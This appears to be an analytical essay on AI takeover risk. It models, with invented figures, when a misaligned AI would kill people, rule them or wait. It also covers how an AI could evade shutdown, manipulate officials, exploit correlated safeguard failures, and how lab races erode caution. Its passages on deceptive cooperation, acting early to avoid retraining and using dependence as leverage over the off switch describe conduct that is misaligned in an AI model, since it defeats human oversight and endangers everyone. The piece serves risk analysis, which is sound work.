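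One reader complained that the post doesn't try to imagine how an AI would solve these problems, and so overlooks partial remedies. If everyone died, the AI would be left with every chip, vehicle and fuel store on the planet, and most other demand for electricity would disappear. It could start from one well-supplied site. The existing chips would probably last for years, so the AI would need only a good chance of building a working chip factory before they wore out. It might then survive killing everyone, and its chances would improve as people installed more robots and solar panels.

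Another reader argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once would already have secured its independence, or would at least see the danger and avoid such an obvious mistake. AI Impacts could accept most of this, because its argument is about an AI that attacks too early, and the reader says a competent AI would attack later.

### The gamble as an inequality

Let C be the value to the AI, measured by its own goal, of continuing to cooperate with people. Let W be the value of winning, p the chance of winning, and s the chance of surviving afterwards without people. If failure at either stage is worth nothing, killing everyone is better than cooperating only if

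p × s × W > C.

An AI that plans to keep people at work after taking control has to win, and then it needs them to go on working. If r is the chance that they do, the condition becomes p × r × W > C. The invented numbers below only illustrate how the conditions behave, with C set at 1 and p at 0.5.

| Plan | Value of winning (W) | Chance of lasting afterwards | Expected value | Better than cooperating? |
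|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 10 | s = 0.02 | 0.1 | No |
| Take over and keep people working | 10 | r = 0.6 | 3 | Yes |
| Take over and keep people working | 1.2 | r = 0.6 | 0.36 | No |

The AI in the first two rows has the same goal and the same chance of winning. Because it needs people, killing them would be a terrible plan, but ruling them is still attractive. The AI in the third row has little to gain from power, like the agent that only wants to fetch milk, so it doesn't attempt a takeover. The low value of winning holds it back more than its dependence on workers does, because even with r at 1 the plan would be worth only 0.6.

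C can also be small, and an AI's need for people restrains it only if they offer it something it would lose. Suppose the AI expects its developer to delete it next month, so continued cooperation is worth only 0.05 to it. Killing everyone, at 0.1, is then better for the AI than continuing to cooperate. It would still prefer the takeover, at 3, if that were possible, but dependence alone no longer rules out killing everyone.

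Winning and surviving are linked, though the formula treats them as separate. A long fight would wreck power lines and scatter workers, lowering both s and r. People could also do damage on purpose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, compare this with a retreating army burning its own crops, and suggest that humanity might build a "dead hand" system to destroy whatever an AI would value if it took over. Such a system would make an attack less attractive, but an accident or false alarm could set it off when no AI had attacked.

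### Why an AI might wait

With the numbers in the table, killing everyone becomes better for the AI than cooperating once s rises above 0.2. A patient AI that expected robots to take over more of the work could cooperate until then and attack afterwards. While it cooperated, it would behave much like a friendly AI, so good behavior while AI needs people is weak evidence of what it will do later.

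The biggest risk for an AI that waits is that it may be shut down or replaced first. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that a company has a strong incentive to shut down or reprogram a system that is even partly misaligned. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent is worth much more to the owner. Companies also retire models for ordinary commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT less than two years after its release.

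Suppose a takeover that keeps people working is worth 3 today, as in the table, and that in five years p will have risen to 0.7 and r to 0.9, making the same plan worth 6.3. These numbers are again invented. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that its developer retrains or replaces it, the AI has a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years, so waiting is worth about 3.7. At 20 per cent a year, waiting is worth about 2.1, and the AI does better to act at once. Waiting and acting at once are worth the same at roughly 14 per cent a year. The AI would also gain from cooperating in the meantime, which is a reason to wait a little longer.

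Few models now stay in service for five years, and Lee expects full automation to take decades. A misaligned model therefore has little reason to wait for full automation unless something with the same goal will still be running by then. It might copy itself somewhere safe or influence the training of its successors, but it might not need to if similar training gives them similar goals.

Rival systems also shorten the wait, because another AI might take control first and would have no more reason than people do to tolerate a competitor. *But why would the AI kill us?* applies the same reasoning to humanity after a takeover. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first, so leaving them alone would be risky even if they could never beat the AI themselves. But an AI that still needed people could deal with this risk by controlling the chips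 and laboratories, without killing the people who ran the power stations.

Frequent retraining and close monitoring make it harder for a misaligned AI to wait for a better opportunity, but they also give it a reason to act early. On balance, that is probably better for people, since an early attempt comes from a weaker system and is more likely to fail. The benefit is much smaller if a failed attempt can still do enormous damage.

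### Ants, and what people could sell

An AI that could manage without people might still find them useful to trade with. The standard objection is that we don't trade with ants, but Grace (2023) thinks that's because we can't tell ants what we want or what we'd pay, a problem an AI wouldn't have with us. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending cracks in awkward places or leaving the house when asked. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour.

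Grace also argues that force is a poor substitute for trade when the valuable thing is a skill. Attacking an ant colony yields some dirt and a few crumbs, but it doesn't get any pipes cleaned. But being able to communicate with workers makes them easier to coerce as well as easier to hire. An AI could threaten a technician into doing a job, which people can't do with ants. People already communicate well enough with sheepdogs to get skilled work from them without negotiating what the dogs receive in return.

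She concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us, because ants can do things that we can't, while AI may come to do everything that people do. She doubts that this has to happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while. If they do, her argument supports the second row of the table as much as it supports peaceful trade, since useful people are worth keeping whether or not they are free.

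### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein think that trade could last much longer, even after AI is better than people at every task. Their argument relies on comparative advantage. Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. The choice depends on the value of what else each of them could be doing, not on who is better at tax returns.

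They apply this to an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It can repair its own computers better than any technician, but steering a repair robot uses chip time that it could spend finding primes. Hiring people leaves the chips free for mathematics. The AI could pay them with something it can easily provide, such as the formula for a vaccine.

A person's time is limited, but an AI can copy itself, so Salib and Goldstein ask what an AI would be short of instead. If it is short of chips, people are good trading partners, because they don't need AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy. The AI would then do better to take over the world's power production and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

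Even when chips are the scarce resource, an AI may stop finding it worthwhile to support human workers. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping a worker alive takes 100 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, and that a robot would need 20 kilowatt-hours and 10 hours of chip time to do the same day's work. Using the worker takes 80 extra kilowatt-hours and saves 10 chip-hours, which makes sense for the AI if a chip-hour is worth more than 8 kilowatt-hours to it. If better software cuts the robot's chip time to one hour, a chip-hour has to be worth more than 80. The worker still has a comparative advantage at the job, but the job may no longer pay enough to live on. Something like this happened to horses when cars and lorries arrived. Salib and Goldstein are right that comparative advantage doesn't run out as AI improves, but it guarantees only that some exchange benefits both sides, not that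 wages stay above any particular level.

Comparative advantage also shows only that trade can be better than having no dealings at all. A powerful AI could also take what people own and force them to work. To show that it would choose trade, one has to explain why using force would leave it worse off.

### Contracts instead of conflict

Salib and Goldstein present their explanation as a game. Under present law an AI is its owner's property, and people and the AI can each either attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes switching the AI off or retraining it, which a company may do to its own software whenever it likes. If both sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both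 attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A promise not to attack wouldn't help, because after an attack the victim would be unable to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. People and AIs could then make many small bargains that courts can enforce. In their model, each completed bargain gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 bargains both have more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. Peace becomes the best outcome for both, but mutual attack remains stable because neither side would want to stay peaceful while the other attacked.

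They leave out discounting, the lower weight an agent gives to later gains, and say that including it would generally only mean more bargains. That holds only for very patient agents. If each bargain counts for δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 from a successful attack only when δ is above 0.9994. With one bargain a day, the trade is worth less than a successful attack if it has more than about a 20 per cent chance of ending each year. An AI that expects its owner to replace it within a year or two faces a much higher chance than that. The right to sue for damage is meant to reduce this risk, so the proposal depends on the AI believing that courts would protect it against its developer.

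The model also assumes that an attack ends trade. That is true if the attacker kills the other side's workers, but a takeover that keeps people at their jobs would preserve much of the value of their labour. Free workers may still be worth more, because unwilling workers hide what they know, work slowly and break things. Guarding them also takes a lot of effort, though an AI that could watch every worker through a camera might need much less.

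The case for peace also depends on how much a war would destroy. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Any settlement that gives both sides more than 40 per cent is better for both. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it can expect 72 per cent from war and people only 8 per cent. A settlement is still possible, but people may have to accept little more than 8 per cent. If the AI could win without damaging anything, no settlement would be better for both sides than war.

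An agreement made while the two sides were equally strong would therefore become less stable as the AI grew stronger, and people who saw this coming might want to act first. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves, partly because a sudden gain in power could upset the balance between the two sides. They also concede that rights would not restrain an AI that could win easily and needed nothing from people.

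Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and an experiment in which Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of war also find that countries that depend on each other economically fight less. But in all these cases, neither side could easily get rid of the other. Salib and Goldstein describe a more unequal case in a footnote. The Portuguese Inquisition went after rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their wealth, which drove trade away and impoverished the country. The merchants' usefulness to Portugal didn't save them, because the people who profited from robbing them were not the ones who bore the loss.

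### Mitochondria and cattle

A popular version of the dependence argument compares people with mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with most of their usable energy. On this view, an AI that wiped out humanity would be as foolish as a person who got rid of their own mitochondria. The comparison works well for today's AI, which would fail without human labour much as a cell fails without energy.

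It is less encouraging as a picture of the future. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Over time most of their genes moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared, and they can no longer live on their own. They are safe because nothing has replaced them, but they don't control what the cell does. People in the same position in an AI civilisation would be indispensable but have no control over it.

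People who reject the argument tend to point to livestock. Humans keep enormous numbers of cattle, pigs and chickens because they depend on them for meat, milk and leather. That usefulness protects the species from extinction, but not the individual animals, which farmers raise and kill as suits them. It may not protect the species forever, either. If somebody makes better and cheaper meat without animals, most of the herds will disappear, as most working horses did.

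Neither comparison settles how an AI would treat people. Cattle can't strike or sue, and a farmer doesn't need their expertise. Workers who understand machines their ruler can't yet repair have some bargaining power if they can act together, because they can refuse to work. An AI could reduce that power by spreading the knowledge among more workers, recording what they do or training robots to replace them, all of which employers already have reasons to do.

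### Which acts dependence deters

An AI that needs people has a reason to avoid harm that would damage its own supplies. The strength of that reason depends on the act.

| Act | Does needing people count against it? | When the restraint ends |
|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone | Strongly | When the AI thinks it has a good enough chance of surviving alone |
| Killing most people and keeping a workforce | Partly, because workers need farmers, doctors and a working society | As the necessary workforce shrinks |
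| Taking control and keeping people at work | Only as far as workers might refuse or sabotage the work | When they can no longer refuse together |
| Harming people outside its supply chain | Hardly | It barely applies at any time |
| Gaining influence without violence | No, and it may favour this route | It never applies |

An AI could need people without needing everyone. If it needed 50 million workers, that would be less than 1 per cent of the world's population, though including their families and the people who feed and treat them would raise the number a good deal.

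The restraint also works only on an AI that plans far ahead, understands what keeps it running and expects to be around to benefit. An AI that only has to finish a task by Friday has no reason to care whether the power grid works next year. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face volunteered to wreck their own runs, so some existing agents don't put their own continuation first. An AI might also misjudge how much it depends on people. In the discussion under *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, one reader imagines a fairly weak AI that plays the part of a villain, seizes enough computers and communications to cause a disaster, and discovers that it needs maintenance only when nobody is available to provide it. The reader compares this with a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. Such an AI would soon stop running because it depends on people, but too late to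 prevent the disaster.

Today, a capable, patient AI seems to have a strong reason not to kill everyone, because it needs people, and that should remain true for years. But this restraint could end before AI is fully self-sufficient, whether that takes Cotra's ten years or Lee's fifty, because the AI would act on its own estimate of its chances of surviving without people. With the invented values used earlier, a 20 per cent chance would be enough for it to act, or 11 per cent if it were 90 per cent sure of winning. An AI that overrated its skill at running factories would reach that threshold sooner.

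## What seizing power or causing extinction would require

An AI with a reason to act against people would still need the means to do so. Killing everyone and ruling everyone present different obstacles, and the best-known study of the means covers only killing everyone.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected it to hold because people are adaptable, numerous and widely spread. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.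 Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive.

The team examined three scenarios and reached a different conclusion about each. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes these conclusions from the report.

| Scenario | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too dispersed, and some would probably survive even a nuclear winter |
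| Engineered pathogens | The team could not tell whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI also reached them |
| Deliberate overheating of the planet | A true extinction threat, which may falsify the hypothesis | Enough warming would leave nowhere to live, though AI's part in it is unclear |

The third verdict counts against the hypothesis, but it concerns the physics of the climate more than AI, since people could attempt the same thing themselves. In every scenario, an AI would have to overcome severe constraints. The team concluded that it would need four things:

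1. an objective of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to carry on without people.

Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The fourth is the self-sufficiency that Cotra expects in about ten years and Lee in about fifty. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development over this risk, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. Those measures would help whether the attacker was an AI or a government.

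Ruling out each method separately doesn't rule out extinction. The report accepts that a capable attacker might combine methods, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer's claim that none of these scenarios could happen by accident covers only the scenarios the team studied. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, mentions an extinction that nobody intended. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe out three quarters of all species. But that took an immense time, and no species alive then could notice the change and stop it.

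### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied that an AI would probably take control first. People who seize power by force seldom kill the population they want to rule. They show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. The group cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants.

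The example makes conquest look easier than it was, because German troops had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days and were there to occupy it afterwards. An AI would have to find its own troops. But the example does show that control can require far fewer deaths than extinction. An AI with lasting control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time, or never. Most of RAND's four requirements would then become easier to meet or no longer apply.

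| RAND's requirement | For a takeover that keeps people working | For extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | Not needed | Needed, but the AI could adopt it later |
| Control of key physical systems | Needed, though people could operate them under orders | Already secured |
| Human help and concealment | Needed, above all early on | Less important, since nobody could stop the AI |
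| Carrying on without people | Not needed | Needed only at the end, with no deadline |

RAND's findings therefore don't measure the chance of a takeover. The team deliberately chose a narrow question and may have answered it correctly. But the main protection it found is that people are dispersed across the planet, which has little bearing on who governs them. People in a remote village might well survive a pandemic without having any control over armies or power grids.

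Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how the safeguards against such disasters could fail, give a formula that makes the gap easier to see. They count three permanent outcomes as existential: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a lasting loss of human influence. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E any of the three outcomes, and Q the chance of avoiding all three if C happens. Then

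P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose, with invented figures, that C has a 2 per cent chance of happening and that humanity would avoid all three outcomes in 95 per cent of such cases. The first term is then 0.1 per cent. If the chance of losing control without any such catastrophe is 3 per cent, the total is 3.1 per cent, almost all of it from the second term. RAND's evidence that some people would survive bears on part of Q but doesn't affect the second term, which covers takeovers that involve no such catastrophe.

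### Two scenarios in which people keep working

In its reply, the Observatory assumes that an AI could take control more easily than it could kill everyone. Two stories illustrate how an AI might take control.

The first is *AI 2027*, whose bad ending Pinker quotes. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a summary on the NeuroLogica blog, describes how it begins. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds Agent-0 to automate coding, uses it to speed up its AI research, and gets six months ahead of its competitors. It then builds a more autonomous successor, Agent-1. In the full scenario, a later model called Agent-4 has aims that OpenBrain never intended. Its overseers see evidence of this but vote to keep using it because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 designs the next model to serve its own aims. That model becomes a trusted adviser to the American government, which lets it direct the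 construction of factories and robots. In an alternative ending, the overseers slow down and the takeover doesn't happen.

Stock describes a scenario without such a vote, in which a fairly dim AI decides to make people its servants by persuading them that it is serving them. It has them build power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths, put monitoring devices everywhere and hand over control of their weapons. Stock writes that people are already doing all of this, though readers may call the scenario ridiculous. People are doing much of it, but that is not evidence of a plan, because those who expect to make money from AI would build data centres whether or not any AI wanted them. Still, an AI that did have such a plan could begin with much of the work already under way.

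In both stories, people hand over most of the power themselves. The stories help identify the steps an AI would have to take and who could stop it at each one. But no one can check either story in advance, and a series of plausible events is less likely than any single event in it.

### Access and money

An AI needs some way to affect the world outside its own computer. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a model that only produces text can have influence if people or software act on it. Operators may also give it broad access for convenience, so it need not break out of anything to gain more influence. Narrow permissions are the obstacle, because an agent that can only read a database can't alter its records, however clever it is. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at several things before it could cause a loss of control, including gaining access to real-world systems.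 The access that OpenAI's agents gained in July was far short of control of a country's power grid.

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks the physical world is a more basic barrier. His paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, as summarised in Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, identifies three fallacies in fears of an all-powerful AI. The first is the belief that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general. The second is anthropomorphism, meaning crediting machines with human desires and an urge to survive. The third is "omnipotence", the assumption that better calculation brings unlimited physical power. Like Rogoyski, Mueller stresses that AI depends on people for its electricity and upkeep. He adds that it would need something like robots to act for it, and that the laws of physics limit a machine's size and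 computing power.

These are good arguments against an AI that overpowers the world from a server room, but they are weaker against one that gets people to do the physical work. An AI with money could hire them, and the Observatory suggests that it might steal the money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. A company might also give an AI agent a budget and let it place orders. Human rulers have seized power without being omnipotent, and an AI would likewise need only to be stronger than those who resist it.

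An AI would also face obstacles to using money. Under present law it can't own property, so it would have to act through a company or a person. Banks check their customers' identities, large payments leave records, and contractors may wonder what they are building. An AI could easily hide one small purchase, but it could hardly hide the budget of a new power station. A covert AI would do better to spend its owner's money on things the owner already wanted, as Stock's AI does. Such spending would be hard to recognise as a threat, but the owner would still be free to cut it off.

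### Influence over decision-makers

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish an AI's intelligence from its authority. An AI may be able to recommend an action without having the power to carry it out, and a person can usually refuse the recommendation. For the action to happen, the AI has to persuade or deceive that person, or receive permission to act alone.

Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They think the best response is to tackle today's manipulation by training people and developing software to resist AI deception, as is already done with phishing. This should help against lies that somebody can check. It would help less against the adviser in *AI 2027*, whose advice is good nearly all the time. An official who follows it and gets good results has no lie to spot. The bad advice might come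 only after the official had stopped checking, or might concern something few people could judge, such as the design of the next AI.

A stronger obstacle is the number of people an AI would have to convince. Governments divide authority among ministers, courts, legislatures and armies. An AI that won over one president could still face a hostile court or a rival country. On regulation, Mueller similarly argues that AI is a collection of applications, each under its own laws and institutions, so doctors and drug regulators can oversee medical AI while copyright law governs the copying of data.

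That division makes it hard for an AI to capture every institution at once, but it can also keep any one institution from noticing a danger that spans several of them. If one company's model advises hospitals, banks and ministries, a medical regulator will see the advice it gives hospitals but may know nothing about what it does elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that systems built on the same model can share the same weaknesses. A single misaligned model could therefore influence many institutions that believed they were independent.

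### Control of force

Persuasion wouldn't be enough against people determined to resist. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. An AI without robots would need armed people to obey it, or to obey orders that seemed to come from a legitimate government. The second is easier to imagine, because an AI advising a government could help it win an election or crush a rebellion while the army obeyed its usual commanders.

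The Noema essay calls the points at which people could intervene "checkpoints". One is the building of autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, which Richards and colleagues write should cause alarm whether or not superintelligent AI exists. They argue that a superintelligent AI can't physically hunt people but could in theory kill large numbers of them if it controlled such weapons. They also expect wide agreement that autonomous AI should have no place in the nuclear chain of command. Keeping it out would preserve one of the main obstacles to a takeover by force.

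Ordinary weapons are a harder case, because an army gains an advantage each time it lets machines react faster than soldiers can. Each drone reduces the number of people who would have to obey an AI for it to take control of a country. No single drone would give it control, but nobody has a clear way to tell when that number has become too small. A dictator who wanted an army that never refused orders would reduce the number on purpose, without any prompting from an AI.

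### The off switch

An AI that gained power would have to keep it, and its opponents might be able to switch it off, which earlier rebels could not do to their rulers. Axios reports that researchers are working on kill switches for rogue agents. Mueller similarly argues that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong. His example is an AI in a boat-racing game that scored more points by going in circles than by finishing the race, which he attributes to a fault in the scoring.

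The example is fair, and current models are mostly this easy to correct, but somebody has to notice the fault first. The boat's fault was easy to see because it was going round in circles on a screen. OpenAI, by contrast, took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to connect the attack with its own agents. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a shutdown can work only if people recognise the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without causing something worse.

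The last condition depends on what else the AI is doing. If it also runs a hospital network or directs a country's freight, an organisation may have the legal right to switch it off, and the key to the server room, but no acceptable way to run those services the next day. Stock describes an extreme version of this, though he doesn't believe in the scenario. An AI spends 100 years making itself indispensable, then turns itself off without warning. Most people die within months because they have forgotten how to live without it, and the AI later starts up again in an empty world.

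The plan would fail if enough people had kept working generators and seed stores, or if the machines didn't restart after years without maintenance. But the AI wouldn't need to carry it out. If people believed the AI could stop working and that they couldn't cope without it, the threat alone would keep them from switching it off. Dependence can therefore protect an AI as well as people, and whichever side could manage longer without the other would have the stronger position.

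### Safeguards that fail together

An AI that tried to take over would have to get past several safeguards, and its chance of doing so would depend heavily on whether they could fail together. If each of five safeguards stopped 80 per cent of attempts, and they failed independently, only about 3 attempts in 10,000 would get through. But Sienicki and Sienicki caution against assuming independence, because safeguards may share the same infrastructure, information or mistaken assumptions. If a single fault disabled all five during 5 per cent of attempts, perhaps because they all relied on the same monitoring model, at least 5 per cent of attempts would get through. That is more than 150 times as many, even if each safeguard still stopped 80 per cent of attempts when tested separately.

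The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt had a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, an AI that could try 1,000 times would have about a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but people would tighten security after discovering the first one, which is the main reason that failed attempts help defenders if they are noticed.

### Which obstacles weaken as AI spreads

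Wider use of AI weakens some of these obstacles, leaves others alone and may strengthen a few.

| Obstacle | Effect of wider deployment | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Weakens, because agents with more access are more useful | Limits that software enforces, with a fresh review whenever an agent's role grows |
| Need for human hands | Weakens as robots improve, and matters less if an AI can hire people | Records of who ordered the work and why |
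| People who can refuse | Weakens if they approve whatever the AI proposes, or if machines replace them | Time and expertise to examine proposals, and no penalty for saying no |
| Soldiers who can disobey | Weakens as weapons become autonomous | Human control over the decision to use force |
| The off switch | Weakens as essential services come to rely on the AI | Independent backups and staff who can work without it |
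| Rival institutions and AI systems | Could go either way | Different models, owners and sources of information |
| Physical limits on computing | Unchanged | Nothing needed |

Physical limits are the most dependable item in the table but the least useful, because an AI could rule a country long before it reached them. Rival systems are harder to judge. AIs from several companies could watch one another and report misconduct, which would make a secret takeover more difficult. But if they were trained similarly, they might share blind spots. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other at humanity's expense.

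Richards and colleagues expect people to have plenty of warning. They wrote in 2023 that mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making were nowhere near fully automated, that robotics was advancing far more slowly than AI, and that each major step towards automation would be a checkpoint at which people could intervene. They count the growth of AI's energy use as a checkpoint too, since "data centers do not build themselves." This is a reasonable argument against a sudden takeover. But people have to be willing to stop at a checkpoint, and governments and companies have been rushing to expand data centres. Each new site has a commercial justification, and refusing it would mean giving up revenue to avoid a danger that nobody could trace to that site.

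The ability to switch an AI off is easier to test than most of these obstacles. A bank or an electricity company could try running for a day without its AI and see what stopped working. If it couldn't get through the day, its managers would know that they had the authority to switch the system off but little practical ability to do so, and they would know which skills and equipment they needed to restore.

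## Why profit-seeking firms might accept catastrophic risks

Many of the obstacles to an AI takeover will last only while companies are willing to give up revenue to keep them. If the pursuit of profit is the main danger, companies' reluctance to give up revenue causes the harm directly. A firm that means no harm can still choose an action that leaves the world much worse off, because most of the damage falls on other people.

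### A release worth 50 billion dollars

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a new AI model will earn a company $50 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, perhaps by disabling power grids and payment systems. The company is worth $1 trillion. Limited liability lets victims claim what the company owns but not its shareholders' homes and savings, so the shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion.

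| | No disaster (99 per cent) | Disaster (1 per cent) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | +$50 billion | +$50 billion − $1 trillion | +$40 billion |
| Everyone, including the company | +$50 billion | +$50 billion − $10 trillion | −$50 billion |

Suppose a company would earn $50 billion by releasing an AI model. If its own expected loss from a disaster is $10 billion, it expects to profit from the release, even though society's expected loss is $100 billion. Nobody at the company needs to be malicious or misjudge the odds for this to happen.

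The release would be worth it for society as a whole only if the risk were below 0.5 per cent, but the company would go ahead at any risk below 5 per cent. The range of risks worth taking for the company but not for society is wider when the company has less to lose. A start-up worth $100 billion with the same opportunity would go ahead at any risk below 50 per cent.

Even a company that could afford the full damages would pay only if victims could trace the harm to it and win in court, which lowers its expected loss further. But customers may gain more from the model than they pay for it. If that extra benefit came to $60 billion, the release would be worth the risk for society as a whole, though the people ruined by a disaster might not be those who benefited. Some shareholders also own part of almost every other company, so a disaster would cost them far more than their stake in this one.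 They have a reason to want caution, but they don't decide on releases.

### When a rival may go first

Two models of a race explain why executives might not be careful about approving a release, even though a big enough disaster would hit them too.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Safety precautions slow the teams down. The team with the highest score for capability minus precautions wins, and its level of precaution is the probability that its AI does no harm. The model also includes enmity between teams, which is 0 if a team likes a rival's success as much as its own and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

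Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 on a scale where complete safety sets a team back by 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the other team can overtake it by dropping just below 0.2. With enmity at 0.5, the other team has no reason to do that, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own. A 40 per cent chance that the leader succeeds is worth as much to it as a 20 per cent chance of succeeding itself. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better to cut corners and win. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake it is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. That level is 0.4 here. It falls to 0.2 if enmity is 1, and the leader can be completely safe if enmity is 0.2 or less.

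Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams can make the race more dangerous, partly because it tends to narrow the gap between the best two. To their surprise, the danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team can't tell how much safety it would have to give up to win if it doesn't know how far behind it is.

The second model dates from December 2025 and makes a stronger claim. According to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of a shared disaster makes no difference to whether competitors deploy a dangerous system. Two sides, which could be countries or companies, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Let V be the value of a working AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each side if it isn't, I the cost of deploying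 it, and S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are

Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares them. Going first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV exceeds I, however large D is. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive. In the AGI race, a competitor that waits suffers the same disaster as one that deploys.

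Suppose that deploying an AGI costs $100 billion and that the AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. A safe AGI would be worth $1 trillion, all of which would go to the winner, while a disaster would cost each side $10 trillion.

| Outcome for one competitor | If the AGI is safe | If it is not | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | +$0.9 trillion | −$10.1 trillion | −$0.2 trillion |
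| Its rival deploys first | 0 | −$10 trillion | −$1 trillion |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A firm that deploys first can expect a loss, but it can expect a larger one if its rival deploys first. If a disaster cost each side $100 trillion, both expected losses would be far larger, but deploying first would still be better by $800 billion. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which competitors deploy despite expecting a loss. This range grows as the cost of a disaster grows.

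The last row is the best outcome for both sides, and Tan's comparison leaves it out. He assumes the race is already under way, so that if one side waits, the other will deploy. Without this assumption, the shared risk matters again. A competitor that waits loses $1 trillion on average if its rival deploys and nothing if its rival also waits. With these figures, it should deploy first only if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival would otherwise deploy. If a disaster cost each side $100 trillion, that chance would have to be more than 92 per cent. A worse disaster is therefore a stronger reason to wait, unless the competitor is certain that its rival will deploy.

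Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that the model describes the choice before a race begins. But competitors can also learn what their rivals are doing and change their minds during a race, so Tan's result depends on what competitors believe about each other.

It also depends on second place being almost worthless, because the reason to go first disappears as S approaches one half. Tan expects S to be close to zero because the first AGI would give its owner military and economic dominance. That may be true of a future system, but today several companies sell competing models released within months of one another, and coming second hasn't ruined any of them.

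Tan adds what he calls a "saviour premium". If a competitor thinks its own AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 per cent, the risk of a $10 trillion disaster adds $1 trillion to the value of going first. This premium grows with the cost of the disaster, so the people who worry most about a disaster may have the most reason to hurry. If the competitor is right, both sides are better off if it goes first than if its rival does. But both competitors can believe that their own AGI is safer, and at least one of them must then be wrong.

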